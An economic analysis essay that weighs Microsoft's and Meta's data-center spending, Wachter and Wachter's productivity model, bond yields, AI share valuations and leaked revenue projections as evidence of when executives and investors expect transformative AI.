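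Microsoft told Reuters that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but would keep growing in every region, and still planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year. It didn't say that it had ordered too much. It gave landlords a different reason, delays in power and facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025). TD Cowen pointed out that Meta had once used the same reason to get out of leases of its own.

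Microsoft's capital spending rose by more than half in 2025, so an outsider who looked only at spending would have missed the pause. Most of the abandoned sites would have opened years later. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028, but lowered his forecast to about 9.5 after the pause.

### What Nadella expects from AI

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Satya Nadella in February 2025 (*Satya Nadella*), just as the first reports of canceled leases came out. Nadella called companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. That is a demanding standard, since the world economy normally grows about 3% a year, but it is a standard for transformative AI. Nadella objected to the AGI label and to companies awarding it to themselves.

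Patel replied that 10% growth would add about $10 trillion of output every year. He asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion instead of $800 billion if Nadella thought that was possible within a few years. Nadella agreed with the arithmetic but said that supply and demand have to match at some point, so he watched Microsoft's revenue from running AI models as a check on how much to build. When Patel brought up the railways, whose builders hadn't waited for ticket sales, Nadella answered that "there was a lot of money lost."

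He also predicted that the industry would build too much. Companies and governments had all heard that they needed more computing and power, so they would race each other to build it, and prices would fall. Microsoft both builds and leases, and Nadella said he was thrilled to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. A buyer who expects a glut has a reason to wait even if he also expects AGI in 2028, because he could prefer to rent at a low price that year rather than build at a high one in 2025.

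Nadella was more specific about timing in November 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him again, this time with Dylan Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He thought AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but he noted that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up in economic growth because companies had to change how they worked. He suggested that AI might compress such a change into 20 or 25 years. Taken literally, this puts the full economic effect in the late 2040s, about 15 years after the latest date Amodei considers plausible for trillions in AI revenue. Nadella also said that researchers would need five to eight more breakthroughs on the way to superintelligence.

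Dwarkesh Patel then asked what a cloud company should do if it expected AGI around 2040, given that its chips wear out in about five years. Nadella said he would split the budget between research compute and capacity for customers. He would treat research compute like any other research expense, and might increase it tenfold every 16 months or two years. He would let customer demand set the rest, and build somewhat ahead of it. Under this rule, a leader's timeline directly affects only the research budget. Microsoft doesn't publish that budget, but it was probably small at the time, since Nadella said the company had trained its latest in-house text model on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

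### Three explanations for the pause

TD Cowen mostly blamed OpenAI, saying Microsoft had decided not to support additional OpenAI training work. Nadella gave a similar account in November. He said Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company," because a customer as large as OpenAI would eventually build its own data centers and leave. Oracle took the business, and Dylan Patel expected Oracle to grow from a fifth of Microsoft's size to larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027.

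Microsoft still took a great deal of business from OpenAI, including a $250 billion commitment made two weeks before the interview came out. Nadella was evidently willing to have OpenAI as his biggest AI customer, but objected to having it as nearly his only one and to the short contracts it wanted.

Nadella also gave reasons to spread construction over time and across countries. Each new generation of Nvidia's chips needs more power per rack and different cooling, so a company that builds several gigawatts at once is stuck with one generation for the four or five years it takes to write the chips off. Nvidia had begun releasing new generations faster, which made this worse. Nadella asked whether he wanted to build an extra 3.5 gigawatts in 2027 when he could spread them over 2027 and 2028. He also needed some of the capacity outside the United States because of European rules on where customers'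 data may go. Dylan Patel objected that Microsoft could have built the sites anyway and used them for its own products. Nadella replied that he might prefer to build in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates.

Some numbers make both explanations more convincing. At Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 billion a year and Amodei's rent of $10–15 billion, a company renting out a gigawatt of computing makes $1.5–6.5 billion a year if a customer uses it and loses $8.5 billion if no one rents it. At these figures, the newsvendor formula gives the most profitable amount to build as one that demand has only a 15% to 43% chance of falling below. A company that rents out bare computers should therefore build less than its median forecast of demand, whatever it thinks about AGI. Microsoft makes more money when the customer also buys storage, databases and software, and Nadella said he didn't want bare computing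 to crowd those sales out.

But by the same numbers, Microsoft could have afforded to keep the sites. Leaving all 3.5 gigawatts empty for a year would have cost about $30 billion, less than its operating profit of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Suppose Nadella had thought that owning this capacity in 2028 would be worth an additional $500 billion to Microsoft if AGI arrived by then. A 6% chance of AGI would have justified the risk of an empty year. Either he thought the chance was lower or, more likely, he thought the capacity would be worth much less than $500 billion, because Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's models for about seven more years and would share in any early success.

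Nadella's views on AGI probably made the pause easier without causing it. A leader who expected AGI in 2028 would have worried less about OpenAI's ability to pay and about owning last year's chips. But if doubt about AGI had been the main cause, Microsoft would probably have kept building slowly until Nadella changed his mind. Instead, by November 2025 he was starting many more sites and renting whatever he could find, even though he still expected the transition to take decades.

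### What waiting cost

Microsoft signed a contract with the neocloud Nebius in September, then with IREN (formerly Iris Energy) and Lambda in the weeks before the November interview. The Nebius contract was worth $17.4 billion and the IREN contract $9.7 billion, both over about five years. IREN is supplying 200 megawatts of computing, so Microsoft pays it about $9.7 billion per gigawatt per year. That is only about 14% more than Epoch AI's estimate of what an owner pays, so Microsoft lost little by waiting to see the demand and then renting.

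The larger cost to Microsoft was in sales it couldn't make. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Azure, its cloud business, grew 48% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $33.2 billion for the quarter, but Microsoft was still short of capacity. It had planned to spend more than $50 billion that quarter and spent $45.2 billion. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that the difference came from rented capacity that had slipped to the second half of the fiscal year.

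Nadella may still get his cheap leases in 2028, but rents were rising in 2026. So far he has underestimated how quickly customers would use up computing capacity. Someone with a very short AGI timeline could have made the same mistake about two years of demand, as Amodei did when he ordered too little computing for Anthropic.

### What Meta bought in 2025

Meta began 2025 behind its competitors, and the Llama 4 models it released in April disappointed many developers. In June it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

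Meta then tried to hire the best researchers from OpenAI, Google and others. Reporters wrote of pay packages of $100–200 million. Zuckerberg said those figures weren't accurate by themselves, but he defended very high pay, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. He argued that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the top 50 to 70 researchers, and that researchers want to work where each of them gets the most computing. At $200 million each, 70 researchers would cost $14 billion. If Meta spent $300 billion on computing, the researchers would pay for themselves by making that computing 5% more useful. By November, Dylan Patel put Meta's total spending on talent at more than $20 billion. But Meta had by then restructured the new division and frozen hiring in it, as Windows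 Central reported.

These purchases are better evidence of Zuckerberg's beliefs than Meta's chips are. A leader who only wanted to choose better advertisements might buy the same chips, but would have little use for dozens of researchers at that price. If Meta had to pay extra because it was behind, that would explain why it paid more than Google did, but not why Zuckerberg thought catching up was worth $20 billion.

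Zuckerberg announced two very large clusters in July 2025. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, was to reach one gigawatt in 2026. Microsoft had paused three Ohio sites three months earlier, including one in the same town. Hyperion, in Louisiana, was to reach two gigawatts by 2030 and could later grow to five. Prometheus is the better evidence of urgency. Most of Hyperion will come too late to matter for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2028, while Meta put some of Prometheus's servers in tents to avoid waiting for buildings.

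Meta's largest spending figure is its least informative. In September 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. According to Fortune (2025), Meta's chief financial officer explained that this included all of its American business operations and new hires as well as data centers. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's capital spending was $19.4 billion and its costs and expenses were $30.7 billion, for a total of about $50 billion. At that rate, it would spend $600 billion in three years. The quarterly total includes foreign spending and counts some equipment twice, when Meta buys it and as it depreciates, so Meta did need to increase its spending to keep the promise, but not by very much.

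### Who owns Hyperion

Meta used outside money to help pay for Hyperion. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a joint venture that will spend about $27 billion on the campus, and Meta kept 20%. The venture borrowed most of the money from bond investors. Starting in 2029, Meta will rent the buildings on four-year leases with options to extend.

Meta leased the campus for only four years, though it should last for decades. The short lease protects Meta against weak demand for AI much less than it first appears to, because Meta also guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay the difference, up to a cap. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI had collapsed, which is also when the campus would be worth least. The arrangement mainly keeps the debt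 off Meta's balance sheet, which would suit Meta whether Zuckerberg expected superintelligence in three years or in 20.

### Zuckerberg's case for building early

Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath in September 2025 that it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. Rani Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side." His example was a company that planned for superintelligence in five years when it was possible in three, and so was out of position for what he considers the most important technology in history.

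The argument doesn't require much confidence in a short timeline. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and loses some larger amount V if it comes early and Meta isn't ready. If p is the probability that it comes early, building ahead is worthwhile when

p × V > (1 − p) × $200 billion

If p is 50%, V only has to exceed $200 billion. If p is 10%, V has to exceed $1.8 trillion, but Zuckerberg may well think that losing the most important technology in history would cost Meta even that much. An observer can't work out p from his spending without knowing V. Zuckerberg's example is more helpful, because both dates he compared were near.

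He has also argued that Meta wouldn't waste the whole amount. On an October 2025 earnings call, he said that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computers for its core business, and in the worst case would stop building until it needed more than it already had. If the core business recovered half the cost, the loss would fall to $100 billion, and V would only have to exceed $900 billion at p = 10%.

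Advertising gives Meta a real fallback, but probably a smaller one than Zuckerberg implies. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $53 billion higher at a yearly rate. Spread over time at Epoch AI's rates for recovering the cost of servers and buildings, Meta's capital spending for 2026 comes to about $28 billion a year before running costs. If better AI produced a little over half of that revenue growth, advertising could pay for the whole year's purchases. But Meta's revenue had also grown 26% in the same quarter of 2025, when it was spending little more than half as much on infrastructure, so faster building hasn't yet sped up growth.

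Zuckerberg has bet early before. He renamed the company after the metaverse in 2021, and its virtual reality business, Reality Labs, has lost tens of billions of dollars since. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta said in October 2026 it would move some of that unit's money to AI. Zuckerberg's record suggests that he spends on what he sincerely believes in, but it gives much less reason to think his beliefs are well timed.

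### Raising money without giving up votes

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, and Zuckerberg said in Meta (2026) that "our investments are paying off." In August he had published an essay that, according to Fortune (2026), predicted "everyone will soon have invention superpowers," but he gave no date.

Meta was also running out of spare cash. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was −$2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. It had bought back $26.3 billion of its own shares in 2025 but none in the last four quarters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* that management showed the board internal forecasts in May in which Meta would raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that fall.

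Selling ordinary shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's control. He has about 60.6% of the votes but owns only 13.4% of the company (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). He told a special committee of directors that he wouldn't support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. The negotiations took eight months and 33 meetings, and the committee discussed resigning. The two sides then agreed on a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta can issue from January 19, 2027. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) shows that Zuckerberg's holding companies approved the new class by themselves, with 56.1% of the votes.

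The committee wanted to act now mainly so that Meta could "secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options." It named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies drawing on the same investors, but also said that Meta had enough money for its current needs. A leader who expects superintelligence soon would want to raise money early, but so would one who suspects that investors' enthusiasm for AI is about to fade.

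The length of the negotiation counts slightly against extreme urgency. Gerut reports that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Instead of raising money that way at once, he chose to spend months protecting a margin of control he didn't yet need. Part of the reason was personal, since the new shares would also let him pay a proposed California wealth tax without selling his voting stock. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, saying that he "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

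*Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reported on October 26 that Meta was planning to sell up to $95 billion of stock, its largest share sale ever. Meta has since launched an offering of 250 million depositary shares, which represent preferred stock that must later convert, and $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A stock. It is selling the Class A stock through forward sale agreements, which let a company agree on a sale now and deliver the shares and collect the money later.

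### Which differences follow belief

The two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 look surprisingly alike.

| July to September 2026 | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92.3 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Revenue growth over a year | 19% | 26% |
| Capital spending | $45.2 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 49% | 54% |
| Free cash flow | Positive | −$2.1 billion |

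Nadella talks about a timeline of decades and Zuckerberg about one of a few years, but both companies put about half of their revenue into data centers, so those shares alone don't show which leader has the shorter timeline. The change over the past year is slightly more helpful. Meta's share was 38% a year earlier, while Microsoft's was already about 45%, so Meta's has grown more, as Zuckerberg's statements would suggest.

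Meta's spending is also better evidence of what its leader thinks than Microsoft's is. Microsoft builds largely for customers, so its total reflects what OpenAI and thousands of other businesses expect to need. Meta builds mainly for itself, and nobody else has promised to pay for Prometheus.

Meta also had more to lose from being late. If OpenAI had built AGI in 2027, Microsoft could have sold it to customers, while Meta would have had to rely on a competitor or on models that others released freely. Even a chief executive with Nadella's opinions might have hurried if he had been running Meta in 2025 with Llama 4 as its best model.

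A leader who controls shareholder votes has more freedom to act on a belief. If Meta wasted $200 billion, Zuckerberg would bear about $27 billion of the loss through his shares, and the other shareholders would bear the rest but couldn't remove him. Nadella's board could dismiss him for a much smaller mistake. Two leaders who expected transformative AI at the same time would probably spend differently in these two jobs, and an observer who ignored voting control would overestimate how strongly Zuckerberg believes in superintelligence.

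Both companies have fallback uses for their computers, so these uses explain less of the contrast. Microsoft can move computers among Azure, Office and its own research, and Meta can use its computers to rank posts and advertisements.

That leaves Meta's spending on researchers and its willingness to build before it had any customers for the capacity as the best signs of Zuckerberg's belief. His response to a downturn would be a clearer sign. If advertising growth slows before superintelligence arrives, he plans to pause building until Meta's needs catch up with the computers it already has. But the new shares will let him keep building with investors' money without putting his majority at risk. Nadella has said he would follow demand, so cutting back in the same slump would reveal little new about his views on AGI.

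## What returns the spending would need

Microsoft and Meta spent similar shares of their revenue on data centers, and neither company's total showed when its leader expected transformative AI. Another approach is to add up the spending of all the large companies and estimate how much AI would have to earn to pay for it. If only an economy transformed by AI could produce that much profit, the people approving the spending must either expect that transformation or be making a mistake.

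### The yearly bill

The owner of a computer has to earn two things from it each year, the value the machine has lost and a return on the money still tied up in it. Economists call the total the user cost of capital:

required profit = (rate of return + rate of depreciation) × surviving capital

Wachter and Wachter count $2.45 trillion of capital spending by the five largest companies from 2024 through 2027, including their own estimate for 2027. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and their model has about $1.67 trillion of capital in place at the end of the period. With a 15% return, which they take as the going rate for a risky business, the yearly bill is:

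(0.15 + 0.25) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $668 billion

The companies would have to earn this amount after paying for electricity and staff but before depreciation. It is almost ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Under less demanding assumptions of an 8% return and 15% depreciation, about $2.1 trillion of capital would remain, and the required earnings would fall to roughly $480–500 billion.

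AI doesn't have to generate all of this profit. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies already had about $620 billion of capital in 2022, which would need to earn $248 billion a year by the same formula. Retail, advertising and ordinary cloud services presumably earned that much then and still can, which leaves about $420 billion a year in new profit for AI to generate.

To earn $420 billion, the cloud companies would need a very large AI industry by about 2028, but not necessarily AGI. In the February interview, Patel put the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year. If the cloud companies keep a third of what AI saves their customers, those customers have to save about $1.3 trillion, or 2.5% of wages. The true figure is higher, because many customers buy through OpenAI and Anthropic, which have costs of their own. But good office and programming software could plausibly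 save that much without doing most intellectual work as well as people do.

### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter use a similar calculation to estimate how much more productive AI has become in the eyes of the people buying the hardware. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output, Y, depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

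Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. The model assumes that companies keep investing until the last dollar just breaks even, which happens when its yearly yield equals the user cost:

(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = rate of return + rate of depreciation

If the right-hand side stays the same, so does z/K, the ratio of productivity to capital. A company that wants twice as much capital must therefore think productivity has doubled. This holds whether investors want a 10% or 15% return, as long as the return they want hasn't changed.

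To measure the change, Wachter and Wachter start from 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. They assume that this spending only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the companies must then have had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital, which the model calls K₀. Productivity then rises by some factor G, and companies want G times as much capital. In 2024 they replace a quarter of the old stock and buy all the extra capital at once, and for the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total investment over the four years is:

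I = K₀ × [0.25 + (G − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × G]

Solving for G and putting in the figures, in billions of dollars, gives:

G = (I/K₀ + 0.75) / 1.75 = (2452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69

The spending breaks even if AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. Because the sector made up only about 3% of the economy before the boom, a rise of that size adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of a 0.7% productivity gain over ten years, but far less than an industrial revolution. Companies that expect to do better than break even must expect a larger rise in productivity.

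Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 make up three-quarters of the $2,452 billion. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, G would be about 2.4, or 2.2 with 15% depreciation.

The calculation also doesn't measure productivity directly. In this model, G is the ratio of the new capital stock to the old one, $1.67 trillion to $620 billion. Anything that makes companies want 2.7 times as much equipment counts as a 2.7-fold rise in productivity, including a fashion for chatbots or a shortage that raises the price of memory.

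### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter have no investment data for the years after 2027, so they assume that 2029 and 2030 each bring a 50% chance of another gain of the same size. They chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at those odds, and did not estimate it from what companies spend.

| Scenario | Further gains | Assumed probability | Productivity compared with before the boom | Added GDP | AI capital | Gigawatts, at $12.5 billion each | Gigawatts, at $38 billion each |
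|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | $1.8 trillion | 141 | 46 |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | $4.7 trillion | 380 | 125 |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | $12.8 trillion | 1,020 | 336 |

The first gigawatt column comes from Wachter and Wachter, who convert dollars to gigawatts at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Amodei's range of $10–15 billion. Amodei was giving the cost of a gigawatt per year, but they use it as the cost of building one. They mention in a footnote that another estimate is as high as $40 billion. The last column uses Epoch AI's May 2026 building cost of $38 billion per gigawatt instead, which reduces the capacity by two-thirds.

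The correction changes how Amodei's figures compare with the scenarios. He told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year. That would mean 30–40 gigawatts in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029, or about 450 over the four years. At Wachter and Wachter's conversion rate, 450 gigawatts falls between the transformative and singularity scenarios, but at $38 billion per gigawatt it would take $17 trillion of capital, well above the singularity scenario.

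So far, spending is roughly in line with Amodei's projection. The estimated $1.09 trillion for 2027 would build about 29 gigawatts, although some of that money goes to warehouses and replacements. His projection for the following years is much harder to believe. A hundred gigawatts in 2028 would cost $3.8 trillion, about three and a half times the estimate for 2027. Three hundred in 2029 would cost $11.4 trillion, twice what all American businesses and households put into buildings, equipment and other fixed assets in 2026. Amodei said he was doing the math in his head, and his figures were for the industry, not for Anthropic. If companies expect to follow this path, their orders for 2028 will have to be several times larger than those for 2027, and most companies will have to place them during 2027.

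Wachter and Wachter also try to represent Amodei's "country of geniuses" in their model, as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Their combined output would be $52 trillion, or 22 times the AI sector's output in 2027. Reaching that level would take about three more 2.7-fold gains, one more than in the singularity scenario. Amodei's stated beliefs therefore imply far more growth than is needed to explain the investment data.

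### What the estimate leaves open

The 2.7-fold figure describes a gain that managers think has already happened. It implies no date for AGI, and someone who expects no further progress could accept it. The model separates this gain from later ones by assuming that nobody foresees the gains of 2029 and 2030 until 2028. Wachter and Wachter call this assumption unrealistic and say that foresight would make the earlier gain somewhat smaller.

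Their equations show by how much. If managers already see a probability p of another gain of size G next year, they want extra capital to be ready for it, and the capital stock grows by:

G × [(1 − p) + p × G^(2/3)]^(3/2)

A 2.7-fold increase in capital requires a G of 2.7 if p is zero, but only 1.9 if p is 50%. The same purchases could therefore come from a manager who is impressed by today's AI and expects nothing more, or from one who is less impressed but thinks a large advance is as likely as not within a year. An observer who sees only total spending can't tell which manager placed the orders, and so can't infer when the company expects a large advance.

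The results for individual companies are another reason for caution. When Wachter and Wachter apply the formula to each company separately, they get 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Read as a ranking of belief, these scores put Microsoft's Nadella well ahead of Meta's Zuckerberg, the reverse of what both men say. Much of the ranking depends on how much each company was spending in 2022, when Meta spent $31 billion and Microsoft $24 billion. If Meta had also spent $24 billion, the same later purchases would have given it a score of about 3.1, closing half the gap with Microsoft. Oracle ranks first because it started from only $5 billion.

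The method also assumes that the companies, taken together, are not destroying value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be collectively too optimistic, as they were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and that a winner-take-all race could push total investment above what any consistent set of beliefs would justify. If the productivity gain never materializes, they write, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. They also point to biases in the other direction, since cautious managers may invest less than their beliefs would support.

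### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a separate check, because most bond investors have no data centers to justify. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect AI to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more. A simple version of the relationship is:

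real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, growth of 30% a year would push the rate above 30%. Rates should also rise before the growth arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this waiting period and finds that one-year rates reach 10–16%, partly because people save to secure a larger share of the wealth that AI will create.

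In the post that first set out their argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth 2026), Halperin said that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He thought this ruled out any strong expectation of 30% growth soon. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of the usual 2–3%, and that borrowing by AI companies was probably raising rates by itself.

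A 30-year rate is weak evidence of whether investors see a moderate chance of transformative AI. If they see a probability p that, within 30 years, AI either makes everyone so rich that a bond payment is worthless to them or leaves nobody to collect it, they will pay a fraction p less for a 30-year bond. That raises its yearly rate by −ln(1 − p)/30, so a 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points. If the rate would otherwise be 1.5%, a 30% chance brings it to 2.7%, about where it was in March. If investors were 90% confident of such a future, as Amodei is of his "country of geniuses," the rate would be about 9%. Bond investors clearly don't share his confidence, but they could think transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving by the 2050s.

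Changes in interest rates should be easier to interpret than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 release dates for major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier. Yields changed little around the 13 releases after which forecasters moved the date later.

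The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with thousands of sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, changes as large as those within three weeks of a release would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and changes as large as those within six weeks would do so 13% of the time. The result also depends on which releases are counted. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the combined effect of open and closed models was hard to distinguish from zero.

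In the simple theory, good news about AI should raise yields, so the fall, if real, is in the opposite direction. In an earlier version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted it as investors lowering their growth forecasts. In the current version, they calculate that, with γ at 2, the fall would mean the average release cut either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. They now treat lower growth forecasts as only one possible explanation and conclude that the data can't show which is correct.

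In two of the alternatives, yields can fall because investors expect more growth. The first concerns who gets the gains. In a second model by Maresca, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in such a model the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to have less.

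The second explanation is that faster growth makes American government bonds safer, because it raises tax revenue much more than government spending. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth each year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. By that estimate, a very small improvement in growth expectations could explain the falls in yields around model releases.

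Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole do not see explosive growth as almost certain. Economists would have to agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower rates before they could use rates to estimate investors' expectations more precisely.

### What share prices imply

Investors who buy shares in AI companies are more optimistic. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue that would justify investors' spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. If investors want a 15% annual return and the companies eventually keep a quarter of revenue as cash, the two would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. If investors accept 10% and the companies keep 40%, they would need $733 billion. In the 15% case, about three-quarters of the value comes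 from cash the companies would earn after the tenth year, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

The tenth year is about 2036. Amodei expects AI revenue to reach the trillions by 2030, so even under the stricter calculation, investors could expect that revenue several years later than he does. The spring valuations are at least as consistent with investors expecting a very large software industry as with their expecting AGI by 2028. Peterson also tested the higher valuations that investors were discussing by October, about $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which raise the requirement to $5.37 trillion or $1.41 trillion. He warns that none of this establishes what investors expected.

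People might also buy AI shares out of fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes investors who worry that a sudden advance in AI will take away their income. AI shares would rise in value just when these investors needed money, so they are willing to overpay for them, as people do for insurance. In Chen's model, a 1% annual chance of such an advance roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline, and he reports that they made minor mathematical errors. The argument is still a useful warning that AI share prices could be high even if investors think transformative AI is unlikely in any given year.

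### Why investors and managers may give different answers

Managers and bond investors are partly forecasting different things. A manager at Microsoft needs to know whether customers will pay for more computing, while a bond investor cares about the growth of the whole economy. Both could accept Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, in which productivity in a small sector rises 2.7-fold and GDP rises by 5%. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate only from about 3.6% to 3.8%, too little to notice among the other influences on rates. Record spending on data centers is therefore consistent with ordinary interest rates unless managers expect much larger gains.

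When managers expect AI to have a much bigger effect than bond prices imply, selection may explain part of the disagreement. People who believe strongly in AGI are more likely to start AI companies and to rise within them, while bond prices reflect the views of pension funds, banks and foreign governments. Managers may also be better informed, because they know about unreleased models and customers' plans, but their salaries, shares and reputations depend on the technology succeeding.

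Bond investors and chief executives would also profit differently from being right about AGI. An investor who expects AGI can bet against long-term bonds, but will collect the winnings when, if the theory holds, extra money matters much less. A chief executive who buys computers will own part of whatever produces the new wealth. So bond investors may underreact to a belief in AGI that would lead a chief executive to spend heavily.

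Managers can act directly on the disagreement through long-term borrowing. If Amodei or Zuckerberg expects growth to push interest rates far above today's within five years, he should want to borrow at a fixed rate for 30 years and be willing to pay extra to avoid refinancing sooner. A manager who expects rates to stay about the same has less reason to pay for the longer loan. The comparison works only where lenders offer the company both shorter and longer loans, and a company may also borrow for 30 years because its buildings will last that long.

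## What leaked and published revenue projections assume

Share prices and interest rates reflect what outsiders expect. AI companies also make their own forecasts, because investors want to see how they plan to earn the money back. These investor projections show the revenue, costs and cash flow a company expects in each of the next several years. Companies share them privately with investors, lenders and sometimes suppliers, and the public usually learns about them when someone who has seen them talks to a reporter.

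A company raising money has a reason to project high revenue. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reported that bankers were valuing Anthropic at a multiple of its projected 2028 revenue of $190–200 billion. Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, or 7.7 times that projection. At that multiple, projecting another $10 billion of 2028 revenue would have added $77 billion to the valuation if investors believed it.

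A company that misses its forecast has to explain itself the next time it raises money, so managers may prefer a number they can beat. Going public adds a legal reason for caution, because shareholders are much more likely to sue over a forecast that was too high than over one that was too low. Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus to expect its growth rate to decline.

### How the forecasts moved

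The table lists the main projections reported since 2024. Negative cash flow is cash burned.

| Company | Reported | Years covered | Revenue | Cash flow | First cash-positive year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | To 2029 | $100 billion in 2029 | — | — |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 2025–2030 | $125 billion in 2029, $174 billion in 2030 | −$46 billion through 2028 | 2029 |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 2025–2030 | $145 billion in 2029, $200 billion in 2030 | −$115 billion through 2029 | 2030 |
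| OpenAI | February 2026 | To 2030 | Over $280 billion in 2030 | — | — |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | 2026–2030 | $36 billion in 2026, $350 billion in 2030 | −$278 billion through 2030 | — |
| OpenAI | December 2026 | 2026–2027 | $105 billion in 2027 (unverified) | −$45 billion in 2026, −$40 billion in 2027 | — |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | To 2028 | $70 billion in 2028 | +$17 billion in 2028 | 2027 |
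| Anthropic | Early 2026 | 2026–2028 | Up to $18 billion in 2026, $55 billion in 2027 | — | 2028 |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | To 2028 | $190–200 billion in 2028 | — | — |

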